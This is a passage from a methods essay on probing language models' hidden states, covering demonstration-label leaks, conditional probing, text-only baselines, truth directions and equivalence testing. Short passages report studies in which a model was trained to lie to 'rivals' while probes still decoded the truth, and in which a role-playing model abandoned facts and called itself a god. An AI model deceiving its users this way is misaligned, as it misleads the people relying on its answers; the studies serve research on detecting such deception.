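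10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

A probe that reads only the majority label is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If it ranks the targets by how many of their examples have positive labels, its AUROC is 0.90. Here I(Y;X) is zero and I(Y;D|X) is about 0.45 bits, all of it from the labels of other documents. With random examples, the same probe is right 50% of the time. Testing on held-out documents would not expose the problem, because their prompts also contain retrieved examples.

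Real neighbours can also be informative, though less so than in this example. In the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues, without any language model, the share of deaths among a patient's five neighbours gave a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the share among randomly chosen patients.

Besides the majority label, a probe might pick up the label of the demonstration most similar to the test input. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model's answer tends to follow the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the test input, whether or not that label is right. When one demonstration was identical to the test input, the models copied its label in most cases. Retrieving demonstrations by similarity makes close matches more likely, so the state at the final token may encode the nearest demonstration's label more strongly than the other demonstrations' labels.

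### A leak from a small pool

Random selection can also confound a probe if the target texts and the demonstrations come from the same small pool. Suppose the pool has ten reviews, five positive and five negative, and the researcher draws each target's demonstrations from the other nine without replacement. If the target is positive, those nine contain four positive reviews and five negative ones, so each demonstration is slightly more likely to have the opposite label. If the prompt shows all nine, the majority label is always the opposite of the target's, and a probe can identify the target's label with certainty by counting the demonstration labels.

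The effect shrinks quickly as the pool grows:

| Reviews in the balanced pool | Demonstrations shown | Chance that a demonstration shares the target's label | Accuracy from guessing against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 44.4% | 64.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 49.5% | 51.0% |

Statisticians meet the same leak in leave-one-out cross-validation, where they train a model on all items but one, test it on the remaining item, and repeat this for every item. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, point out that removing item j from N items with average label μ leaves an average of

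(μN − y_j) / (N − 1),

which is lower when the held-out label y_j is 1 than when it is 0. On random data, a dummy predictor that simply returned the negative of this average reached an AUROC of 1. The leak weakened as they held out more items at a time, but the dummy predictor still averaged 0.55 with 100 items held out of 250 to 300.

Ordinary models, by contrast, scored below chance on random data. Logistic regression had a mean AUROC of only 0.23 because its predictions drifted towards the average of the training labels, and holding out an example always shifts that average away from the example's label.

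This asymmetry could distort probing results. A language model that favours the most common label in the demonstrations would lean slightly toward the wrong label, while a trained probe could learn to reverse the signal. The leak would then widen the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers, and researchers might mistake that gap for knowledge that the model does not express.

Drawing the demonstrations from a separate pool prevents the leak. Showing the same number of each label in every prompt also stops the leak through label counts. Austin and colleagues' remedy is to drop one randomly chosen training item whose label is the opposite of the held-out item's. With the pool of ten, this would leave four reviews of each kind.

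### When the text already settles the label

In the worked example the target text gave no information about the label, but in most probing studies it determines the label. A reader can tell that a complaint about cold soup is negative without seeing other reviews. When X determines Y, the demonstrations can't add information about Y, so I(Y;D|X) is zero under all four selection schemes, even if the researcher chose the demonstrations by looking at the label. However, the state could still contain the neighbours' labels, and the probe could rely on them.

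The reason is that I(Y;D|X) leaves out information that the text and the demonstrations share. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) describes a framework that divides the information two sources provide about a third quantity into shared information, information unique to each source, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. I(Y;D|X) is the sum of the information unique to the demonstrations and the synergistic information. The "foo" and "bar" prompts are an example of synergy. Retrieved reviews that mostly agree with an unambiguous target review provide shared information.

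There is no general agreement on how to measure these parts separately, but choosing demonstrations doesn't require it. D should be statistically independent of X and Y together, which is a safer requirement than I(Y;D|X) = 0. A fixed set of demonstrations meets this requirement, as does a random draw from a separate pool. When the requirement is met, a probe that read only the demonstrations would perform at chance. Retrieval fails the requirement by design, because it makes D depend on X.

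### Added information and changed access

Demonstrations can raise a probe's score even when they are the same for every target text and so cannot supply any label information. The score depends on how the state encodes the information as well as on how much information it holds.

Mutual information does not capture this difference. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that, in principle, a last-token state almost surely preserves everything in its prompt, so it holds exactly as much label information as the prompt, however badly the model has processed it. Pimentel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BERT and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

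In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, a definition that fits probing well. For a linear probe, V could be all logistic regressions on the hidden state. Their main illustration is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it.

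Let L_V(Y|H) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Let L_V(Y) be the lowest average that the predictors can achieve without seeing H. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(H→Y) = L_V(Y) − L_V(Y|H).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. When V is restricted, computation such as decryption can increase V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

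A simple example shows how fixed demonstrations could do this. Reviews have favourable or unfavourable wording and are either sincere or ironic, with all four combinations equally common. A review is positive if it is favourable and sincere, or unfavourable and ironic. Suppose that without demonstrations, the model's state has one number for the wording and another for irony. Together they determine the sentiment, so the mutual information between the state and the sentiment is 1 bit. But a logistic regression can only use a weighted sum of the two numbers, so its best fit gives every review a probability of 0.5 and the usable information is zero.

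Now suppose that a fixed set of demonstrations makes sentiment the task, and the model combines the two numbers into a third that is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. A linear probe can read this third number directly, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The demonstrations make information that was already there accessible to the probe, without adding any about a particular review.

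Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found changes of this kind when they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate a model's hidden states for sentences labelled with one of five emotions. When they averaged the states over the target sentence's own tokens, demonstrations made the emotions easier to separate in the early and middle layers, but an instruction listing the five emotions did not.

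The improvement was almost the same when the demonstrations had arbitrary letters as labels, or consistently swapped emotions so that, for example, joyful sentences were labeled "anger". Even demonstrations of another task, such as classifying the topic, helped somewhat. So at these tokens the example sentences mattered much more than their labels. At the last token the labels did matter, and separability was much lower with letters than with emotion words.

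Demonstrations can also make information harder for a probe to read. In the final layers at the last token, adding more demonstrations of one task made the classes of the other tasks harder to separate. Demonstrations can change which directions encode the information without making it much easier or harder to read overall, as they did for the map in the puzzles of Matsutani and colleagues.

### Measuring what a state adds to a baseline

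A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on the demonstrations' labels might train a second probe on those labels alone and subtract its score from the first. This can mislead when the state and the labels contain different information. Suppose the demonstrations are neighbours of the target, and their labels predict the target's label with 83.7% accuracy. A probe on a state that does not encode those labels predicts it from the target text with 75% accuracy. Subtraction gives −8.7 points, even though the state contains information that the demonstrations' labels do not.

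Conditional probing avoids this. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline to both probes and calculate

Score([B; H]) − Score([B; 0]),

where B is the baseline, the brackets mean that one probe receives both vectors joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros in place of the state. The state then gets credit only for what it adds to B, and loses nothing for lacking what B already provides. If the score is the negative of the average log loss, the result estimates conditional usable information, the counterpart of I(Y;H|B) for a restricted set of probes.

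Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to parts of speech, with each word's context-free vector as the baseline. By plain subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits and its second added 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word alone already provided, and context-dependent information survived better than it had seemed.

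For a few-shot probe, B could hold the demonstrations' labels in order. In the worked example, a state that contained only the neighbours' labels would add nothing to B, but one that also reflected an informative target text would. However, B has to cover everything in the demonstrations that could predict the target's label. If the retrieved examples come from the target patient's hospital ward, and that ward has a high death rate, the state may be credited with information about the ward that the labels in B do not capture.

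Another possible baseline is the hidden state of the same target text without demonstrations. The difference measures how much information the demonstrations make available to the probe, but not how they do so. In the irony example, the difference would be a full bit, even though the demonstrations contained no information about the target's sentiment. Retrieved labels could also produce a large difference by supplying information directly. Distinguishing these cases requires checking how the demonstrations were chosen. If they are the same for every target text, any gain must come from a change in the probe's access to information already in the target text.

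### Which conclusion is at risk

A probe's signal can come from the labels of neighbouring demonstrations instead of the target text. If those labels can account for the probe's score, the score is not evidence that the model extracted the property from the target text, which is the most basic conclusion of a probing study. It is not even evidence that the model took the target text into account.

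That conclusion still holds when fixed demonstrations make a property readable. But the demonstrations cast doubt on the broader claim that the model represents the property in an accessible form whenever it reads such a text.

This confound matters a great deal to a researcher studying how the model ordinarily processes reviews. Someone building a classifier that will always use the same few-shot prompt may not care what the model does without it.

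Retrieved demonstrations may lead the model to compute the sentiment of an ironic review while also supplying the sentiment of similar reviews. A linear probe can combine the two, so an AUROC of 0.90 from such a prompt could reflect either one or any mixture of them.

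## What "intrinsic to the target text" can mean

Researchers often remove demonstrations because they want to make a claim about the target text itself. Yuchi and colleagues, for example, did so to isolate what they called the model's "intrinsic encoding" of numbers. The word can stand for at least four claims:

1. The label follows from the text. Someone with enough knowledge and computing power could work it out without any other text.
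2. The model encodes the property when the prompt contains no other text. The prompt may still include a question.
3. The same direction in activation space reads the property, whatever comes before the text. Activation space is the set of all possible hidden states at a layer, and a linear probe's weights w define a direction in it.
4. The text's own tokens encode the property even if nothing in the prompt asks about it.

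Each claim can hold without the next. Whether a review has an even number of letters follows from the review, but a model is unlikely to compute it. Matsutani and colleagues could decode their fruit maps both with and without demonstrations, but the directions differed. If a model computes a review's sentiment only when it reaches the question "Is this review positive or negative?", a probe at the prompt's final "is" might use the same direction after any set of demonstrations while a probe on the review's own tokens finds nothing.

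A single experiment can also support some of the claims and leave others untested. Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probe read bare sentences, so a good score means that the model encodes grammaticality at the sentence's own tokens, without other texts or a question. That score does not show whether the same direction would work if another sentence came first.

### Text-only baselines

Whether the label follows from the text can be tested without a language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual text-only baseline, which turns each text into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight than common ones (TF-IDF), and trains a logistic regression on these lists. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but it uses word counts instead of hidden states. If it predicts the labels of held-out texts,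 the words alone carry information about the label.

A low score is less informative. "The soup was hot, not cold" and "The soup was cold, not hot" have identical word counts, so the classifier can fail even when any reader could give the right label.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it outscores both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. A probe that doesn't may be detecting only which words occurred. But outscoring the text classifier is weaker evidence than this rule implies, because a better classifier might match the probe's score. If the prompt is few-shot and the classifier is given only the target text, the probe's higher score might also come from the demonstrations.

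In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used stronger baselines and a harder test. They probed four models for three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes anything in the outside world. They meant all three labels to be inferable from the request alone, so "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user will probably book a room later.

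One baseline used counts of words and word pairs. Another added short character sequences, and the last used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model built to represent whole texts. Choo and colleagues trained all three on the same 1,600 requests as the probes and tested them on 920 ordinary requests and 220 with misleading wording. One misleading request stated that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asked how many it lists. The title suggests that the model should check a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The table shows how often each classifier got all three labels right.

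| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, range over four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On ordinary requests, the best baseline came within 9 points of every probe, so much of the probes' success could have come from vocabulary. On misleading requests, the probes led by about 20 to 24 points, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain more than the cues the baselines used. But the probes also scored at least 30 points lower than on ordinary requests, so they must have relied partly on the same misleading cues. Language models wrote and screened these requests, and real users may rarely write anything like them.

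Choo and colleagues probed the last token of a prompt that contained only the request in the model's chat format. The model therefore encoded these properties without being asked to classify the request, though not necessarily at the request's own tokens. When asked for the labels in a prompt with four demonstrations, the models got all three right only 54–69% of the time. The researchers describe this as a gap between what the models encode and what they express. However, the probes learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 examples, while the models had definitions and four demonstrations.

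A probe can also beat a text-only classifier on average but do worse on some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for different kinds of reasoning step, and the probes beat text-only classifiers overall in all three models. But the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because such steps tend to use stock phrases.

### Layer-0 baselines

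Another baseline uses the layer-0 vectors, which are the model's token vectors before the first layer. Attention has not yet mixed in information from other tokens, so "cold" has the same vector in every review. Averaging these vectors over a text summarizes its words but largely ignores their order.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared both kinds of baseline on texts expressing one of ten emotions, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. Word counts gave 54.6%, a layer-0 probe 54.5%, and a layer-11 probe 63.6%. The words alone were therefore enough for most of the layer-11 probe's accuracy, and the model's processing added about 9 points.

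The layer-0 baseline has to average over the target text's tokens, leaving out the demonstrations. At the final "is" of a review prompt, the layer-0 vector is the same for every review, so a probe there would score at chance even if the review's words were enough to predict the label.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used layer-0 probes to reassess evidence that models can report on their internal states. In one earlier experiment, researchers ran short descriptions of everyday actions through a model and found the main axis along which the hidden states varied. They labelled each description by which end of the axis it was on. Given examples with these labels, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions. Since the labels came from the model's hidden states, the researchers concluded that it had access to those states.

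Singh and colleagues trained probes on the average of each description's layer-0 vectors, using 100 to 400 examples. These probes matched or beat the model's own predictions, so the model could have succeeded just by learning which words went with which label.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues used probes to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly a model favoured a known fact or a contradictory claim in its prompt. The probes received only the layer-0 vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a conflict. For Gemma-3-27B, the probes were 57% accurate for the fact and 50% for the contradictory claim, compared with 48% and 42% for the model's own predictions.

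Any label computed from a model's hidden states on a bare text is determined by that text, since the model's weights are fixed. The layer-0 results show that the relationship can also be simple, so even a label taken from deep inside the model can be easy to predict from the words.

### Harder cases

The size of 580 can be determined from the numeral alone, but which of two numerals is larger depends on both, so the target text for that question has to be the pair. With causal attention, the first numeral's tokens cannot depend on the second, so they can encode the first numeral's size but not the result of the comparison. That result can be encoded at the second numeral at the earliest.

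A comparison may also take more layers to compute. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B prompts that stated the number of items in two queues, such as 74 and 21, and a rule for turning the comparison into a 0 or a 1. A probe for this digit was at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the digit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The prompt also determined the digit in the comparison task, but the probe could not read it from the early layers.

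Sarcasm is difficult for a different reason. A text-only baseline may well call "Wonderful, cold soup again" positive because it contains a favourable word. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment probes and 0.83 for word counts, and attributes the difference to features such as negation and sarcasm. That is plausible, but measuring how well the probes handle sarcasm would require scoring the sarcastic reviews separately.

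Some sarcasm can't be recognized from the text alone. A reader might need the star rating to tell whether a review that says "What a memorable evening" is sincere. For such a review, demonstrations could add information about the label that isn't in the text. For example, other reviews by the same person might show that the person is usually sarcastic.

A patient's later death is an extreme version of this. A discharge note can help predict whether the patient will die within 90 days, but it can't contain the outcome, and two patients with identical notes could have different outcomes. A probe can at most read an estimate of risk. Zhan and colleagues' probe beat a logistic regression on word counts by an AUROC of 0.025. It beat a logistic regression on vectors from a separate embedding model by only 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Most of the predictive signal was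 therefore available without the probed model's hidden states. It is reasonable to say that the model encodes a risk estimate based on the note.

Finally, the truth of a statement can depend on an earlier premise. "The children are wet" is probably true of a picture if the previous sentence says that four children are playing in water, but it has no determinate label by itself. If the target text is only the second sentence, a probe needs the premise to label it reliably, and a probe that uses the premise is not measuring a property of the target text alone.

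### Truth directions and preceding sentences

Many studies have looked for a truth direction, along which a model's hidden states for true and false statements separate. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how such directions respond to preceding sentences, called premises. Each prompt contained a hypothesis and ended by calling it "correct" or "incorrect", and the probes used the hidden state at that last word. Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on prompts without premises and others on prompts with them, then tested both kinds with real, unrelated and scrambled premises.

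On school science questions, a logistic probe at layer 16 of Llama2-7B gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 with no premise before them, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The premises changed the probe's output appropriately even though its training prompts contained none. Schouten and colleagues found no probe at any layer that was both more accurate than chance and unaffected by the premises.

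The probes also responded to irrelevant text. For each hypothesis, Schouten and colleagues measured how much an irrelevant premise changed the probability and divided this by the change from the real premise. For the same layer-16 probe, the ratio averaged 0.90 for unrelated sentences and 1.04 for random characters, so random characters changed the probability about as much as the real premise did. The best probe trained with premises did better, with ratios of 0.58 and 0.52, but irrelevant text still affected it considerably.

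These ratios measure the size of the change, not its direction, and they can be large simply because the real premise had little effect. They therefore do not show that nonsense makes hypotheses look true as reliably as supporting premises do.

Schouten and colleagues also tested sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the label is partly predictable from the hypothesis alone. One probe trained without premises hardly responded to them but was still 63% accurate. Researchers therefore need a baseline that uses only the target text, even when the label is supposed to depend on the premise.

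In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how much a truth vector's direction changes when a passage is added before a statement. They had four models either support or refute the statement, and computed the truth vector by subtracting the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers but never reached zero.

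The effect on a probe depends on this angle. If v is the truth vector with the passage, the separation that remains along the old direction is

‖v‖ cos θ.

At 60 degrees, half of the new separation lies along the old direction, so that direction still ranks true statements above false ones. At 90 degrees none of it does, and at larger angles the ranking reverses. But the large angles in early layers may matter little, because probes there were usually poor at detecting truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that early truth probes mainly detect whether a sentence is negated.

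Relevance also had an effect, but it varied by dataset. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, relevant passages turned the vector 12 to 14 degrees further than random ones on political fact-checks. On two legal datasets, random passages turned it at least as far.

### Factuality over a conversation

A conversation can reverse a direction completely. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied both answers to each question and trained a logistic probe at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from false ones.

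They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two demonstrations with false answers, one being that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The instruction weakened the separation between factual and false answers, and the demonstrations reversed it, so that the probe scored false answers as more factual.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To find a more reliable direction, they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with labels that followed the facts in both. They tested it on two scripted conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

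The probe's separation of factual and false answers stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

In another script, two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less, even when they contained similar claims. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing, in which the hidden states reflect which answers fit the model's current role rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. They tested only a few conversations, and the scores changed little in a 4-billion-parameter version of the model.

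### Contamination or context?

These results have two competing interpretations. The first is that context contaminates a stable encoding. The sentiment of a review does not change when other reviews precede it, and random characters do not make a hypothesis more or less true. On this view, a model that understands the text should have an equally stable encoding of the property. A probe whose output changes must be responding to something else, probably something that correlated with the property in the probe's training data. A better probe would recover the stable encoding.

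The strongest evidence for this view comes from Jayabahu's main experiment. The prompt states a secret digit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally that digit and a rival the opposite one. With allies, the true digit and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it always lied to rivals. On rival prompts, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000 in the last layer, so the true digit could still be decoded. The ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same hidden states, which on its own might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth.

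Retraining a probe for each context can also exaggerate how much the encoding changes. Jayabahu gave 14 versions of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B and trained a separate ally-only probe on each. These probes' AUROCs on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained on one other version, scored at least 0.875 on all 14.

There is also some evidence that probes can track the wrong thing. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to tell a model's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, then kept it fixed as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong one. The probe seems to have tracked whether the model stuck with an answer more than whether the answer was true. Four other models did not show this on held-out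 questions, so it may not be a general problem.

The weak step in the argument is inferring a stable encoding from a stable property. A model could work out sentiment differently after a set of demonstrations and still get it right. Jayabahu's combined probe was trained on labelled examples from both contexts, so it could find a direction that suited both. Because the prompt stated the digit, the probe may also have been detecting a copy of it. When Jayabahu applied such a direction to comparing two quantities, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a newly trained probe reached 1.000.

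Lampinen and colleagues had also trained on two contrasting contexts, and their direction still reversed in later conversations. Someone who thinks the encoding is stable can reply that opposite-day prompts separate the facts from what the model has been told to say, but not from what suits its role. This may be right, but the same kind of reply could be made after any failure, so they eventually have to find a direction that works in conversations it was not trained on.

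On the other view, a representation always belongs to a text in its context. In a causal model, every hidden state depends on everything before it, and even a bare text has a context, because it looks like the start of a document. What a text means can depend on what came earlier, as with the wet children. Training also rewards a model for predicting what comes next in the whole prompt, which favors encoding what the text means there. This view implies that researchers should ask in which contexts a property is readable, and that asking what is intrinsic to the text is a mistake.

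Schouten and colleagues have some causal evidence for this. When they moved the hidden states of supporting premises in Llama2-13B towards "false" along the truth direction, the probe's probabilities for the hypotheses that followed fell by about ten points. The dependence on context therefore partly reflected inference by the model, which a probe whose output never changed with context would miss.

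However, even when a hidden state depends on context, some readings of it may not. For instance, a linear probe's score stays the same if context moves the hidden state only at right angles to the probe's direction. In practice, readings for the general science questions were nearly stable, as their factual and false answers stayed separated through both long conversations. This view also doesn't justify every kind of sensitivity to context. Random characters have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true, so a large response to them is an error in the model or the probe.

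The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The weaker claim is that in every context a probe can read the property along some direction, which may differ between contexts. The stronger claim is that the same direction works in every context. Results from probes newly trained for each context support only the weaker claim. Testing the stronger one requires a fixed probe and a stated range of contexts, since no experiment can cover them all. On present evidence, fixed directions can work over a fairly wide range of contexts when the context has no bearing on the property, but they can fail badly when the context changes which answer the model is supposed to give.

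## The zero-shot control and how to read its outcomes

The simplest way to test whether a probe result depends on the demonstrations is to repeat the experiment without them. A researcher can train a new probe on zero-shot states and compare its score with the few-shot probe's. This shows how well a probe can read the property from each kind of prompt, but not whether the two probes use the same direction or the same information. To learn that, the researcher also has to test each probe on the other kind of state.

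### Four measurements

Suppose a researcher records the hidden state at the last "is" twice for each restaurant review, once without demonstrations and once after them. She trains a zero-shot probe on the zero-shot states of the training reviews and a few-shot probe on the few-shot states of the same reviews. Testing both probes on both kinds of state from held-out reviews gives four scores:

| | Tested on zero-shot states | Tested on few-shot states |
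|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot probe | How readable is the property without demonstrations? | Does the direction found without demonstrations still work after them? |
| Few-shot probe | Does the direction found after demonstrations work without them? | How readable is the property after demonstrations? |

The few-shot probe's score on zero-shot states is the most direct evidence of where the information comes from, though it is easy to leave out. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, so if the probe still ranks the reviews well, its direction must pick up something from the reviews themselves. It may also pick up information from the demonstrations when they are present. A low score is harder to interpret. The probe may have relied on the demonstrations' labels, or the model may encode sentiment along a different direction when there are no demonstrations.

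A probe trained on zero-shot states and tested on few-shot states, or the reverse, has to stay unchanged. Many researchers standardise hidden states before training, rescaling each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* moved probes between models and kept the original standardisation along with the weights. It also trained a new probe on the second model to find the best score a probe could reach there. Keeping the original standardisation makes sense for prompts too, since recomputing it on few-shot states would adapt the probe to them.

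### What has to stay the same

Both prompts should contain the same target texts, with each text on the same side of the split. Then a difference in score can't come from one set of texts being easier. The comparison is also more precise, because the same difficult texts affect both scores.

The zero-shot and few-shot prompts should have the same wording around the target text, except for phrases such as "as in the examples above", which make no sense without demonstrations. The readout token should also be the final "is" in both, even though demonstrations push it thousands of tokens later in some prompts.

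The researcher should use the same procedure to select layers for the two prompts. It is fairer to select a layer separately for each prompt, using only the training data, because demonstrations can change the depth at which a property is easiest to read. Using the best zero-shot layer for both prompts would favour the zero-shot probe, and the reverse would favour the few-shot probe. The transfer tests, however, need a common layer, because a direction at layer 20 has no particular meaning at layer 30. It helps to report their results at several layers.

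The number of labelled training texts matters too. In the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues, the zero-shot probe's mean AUROC on the development set rose from 0.836 with 100 training records to 0.860 with 4,470, a bigger change than they found between zero-shot and few-shot probes.

### Equal, lower and higher scores

If the two probes score equally well on their own prompts, a probe can read the property that well without demonstrations. The researcher can base a claim on the zero-shot result and drop the few-shot one. But equal scores do not show that the few-shot probe got its information from the target text. The demonstrations may have weakened the model's encoding of the review while supplying labels that made up for the loss. Two probes with equal AUROCs can also disagree about individual reviews, so it is worth comparing their rankings.

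Most people would expect a confound to produce a lower zero-shot score. Suppose the few-shot probe scores 0.90 and the zero-shot probe 0.80. The few-shot probe may rely on the review more or less than the zero-shot probe does, so we can't simply credit 0.10 to the demonstrations and the rest to the review. The possible explanations for the gain depend on how the researcher chose the demonstrations. Fixed demonstrations can only have made the review's sentiment easier to decode, while the labels of retrieved neighbours could account for some or all of the gain. A zero-shot score at chance does not prove that the model can't encode the property, since the model may not compute it without a clear task.

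When the zero-shot score is higher, the demonstrations have made the property harder to read. This is the most convenient result for a claim about the target text, because the better score comes from a prompt without demonstrations. It still doesn't show what the few-shot probe was reading.

### Good scores after retraining, poor transfer

Sometimes both probes do well on their own prompts but badly on each other's. In the fruit-map puzzles of Matsutani and colleagues, for example, the zero-shot and 16-shot probes scored similarly on their own prompts, but the zero-shot probe did much worse on 16-shot prompts. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. Across seven settings, from 0 to 32 demonstrations, transfer generally got worse as the difference between the number of demonstrations in training and in testing grew.

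Matsutani and colleagues found that, for a given puzzle, the relative distances between fruits on the map were nearly the same with and without demonstrations. The map's direction did change, and more so in later layers. The overlap between the zero-shot and 16-shot probes' directions fell from 0.75 at layer 4 to 0.34 at layer 20 and 0.19 at layer 36.

The two retrained scores alone would not have shown this change, and the transfer score alone might have led researchers to conclude that demonstrations destroyed much of the map.

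Poor transfer does not always mean that the direction of the property has changed, though. A linear probe responds only to differences along its own direction, and demonstrations that vary between target texts can add variation there. Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution for positive texts and another for negative texts, both with standard deviation s, and that their means are Δ apart. Then

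AUROC = Φ(Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUROC of 0.86 requires Δ/s to be about 1.53. If the demonstrations add unrelated variation with 1.45 times the original variance s², the AUROC falls to about 0.755, even though the positive and negative texts are as far apart along that direction as before. A retrained probe could recover by choosing a direction with less of the added variation. Repeating the test with one fixed set of demonstrations would help to separate this explanation from a change in the encoding, because the demonstrations would no longer vary between texts.

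Transfer scores can also fall below 0.5, which means the old direction ranks the texts backwards, as in the opposite-day experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. Training a new probe could hide this reversal, because the new probe can learn weights with the opposite sign.

### How close counts as equal

A researcher needs more than a non-significant difference to conclude that two scores are equal. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that such a result is an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none. A real difference can also give a non-significant result if the sample is small or noisy.

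In Zhan and colleagues' test set, for example, the model's AUROC for biliary tract cancer was 0.036 lower when the prompt included five similar patients than when it included five random ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.109 to +0.034). The interval includes zero, so the difference was not significant. But with only 177 patients, 43 of whom died, the data were also compatible with a loss of more than 0.10.

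An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter. If Δ now stands for the true difference between the two scores, the hypothesis to reject is

|Δ| ≥ δ.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard method, which uses two one-sided tests. One must rule out a difference of −δ or lower, and the other a difference of +δ or higher. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies the method to AUROCs and shows an easier way to carry it out. Two AUROCs count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. Zhan and colleagues used the 95% interval, which is stricter.

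Large samples create the opposite problem, since a tiny difference can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than eleven thousand paired trials, so even negligible effects were expected to look significant. It reports the smallest margin for which its data would establish equivalence, rather than choosing a margin itself. This avoids an arbitrary choice, although readers still have to decide whether that margin is small enough.

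*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something substantive, such as a known level of noise. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes using a margin of 0.03 in partial correlation. This was twice an empirical tolerance for differences among the best three layers.

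Zhan and colleagues also chose a margin of 0.03, but for AUROC. They fixed it before running the model on the test set, though they had already seen development results for three cancers. Across all 11 cancers in the test set, AUROC was 0.006 higher with similar patients as examples than with random ones, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.018. The interval was well inside the margin, so they counted the two kinds of example as equivalent.

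A margin of 0.03 can be too wide for a claim about a probe. Their zero-shot probe, for instance, beat word counts by only 0.025. Anyone who dismisses differences of up to 0.03 would have to dismiss that lead too, and with it much of the evidence that the hidden states carry information beyond the words. The margin should be clearly smaller than the effect the study is meant to explain.

Two scores can also be both significantly different and equivalent. With the larger Qwen3-32B, AUROC was 0.009 lower with similar patients than with random ones, with an interval from −0.017 to −0.001. The interval excludes zero but lies inside the equivalence margin, so the difference is probably real but, by that standard, too small to matter.

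### Numerals: a probe and an answer from different prompts

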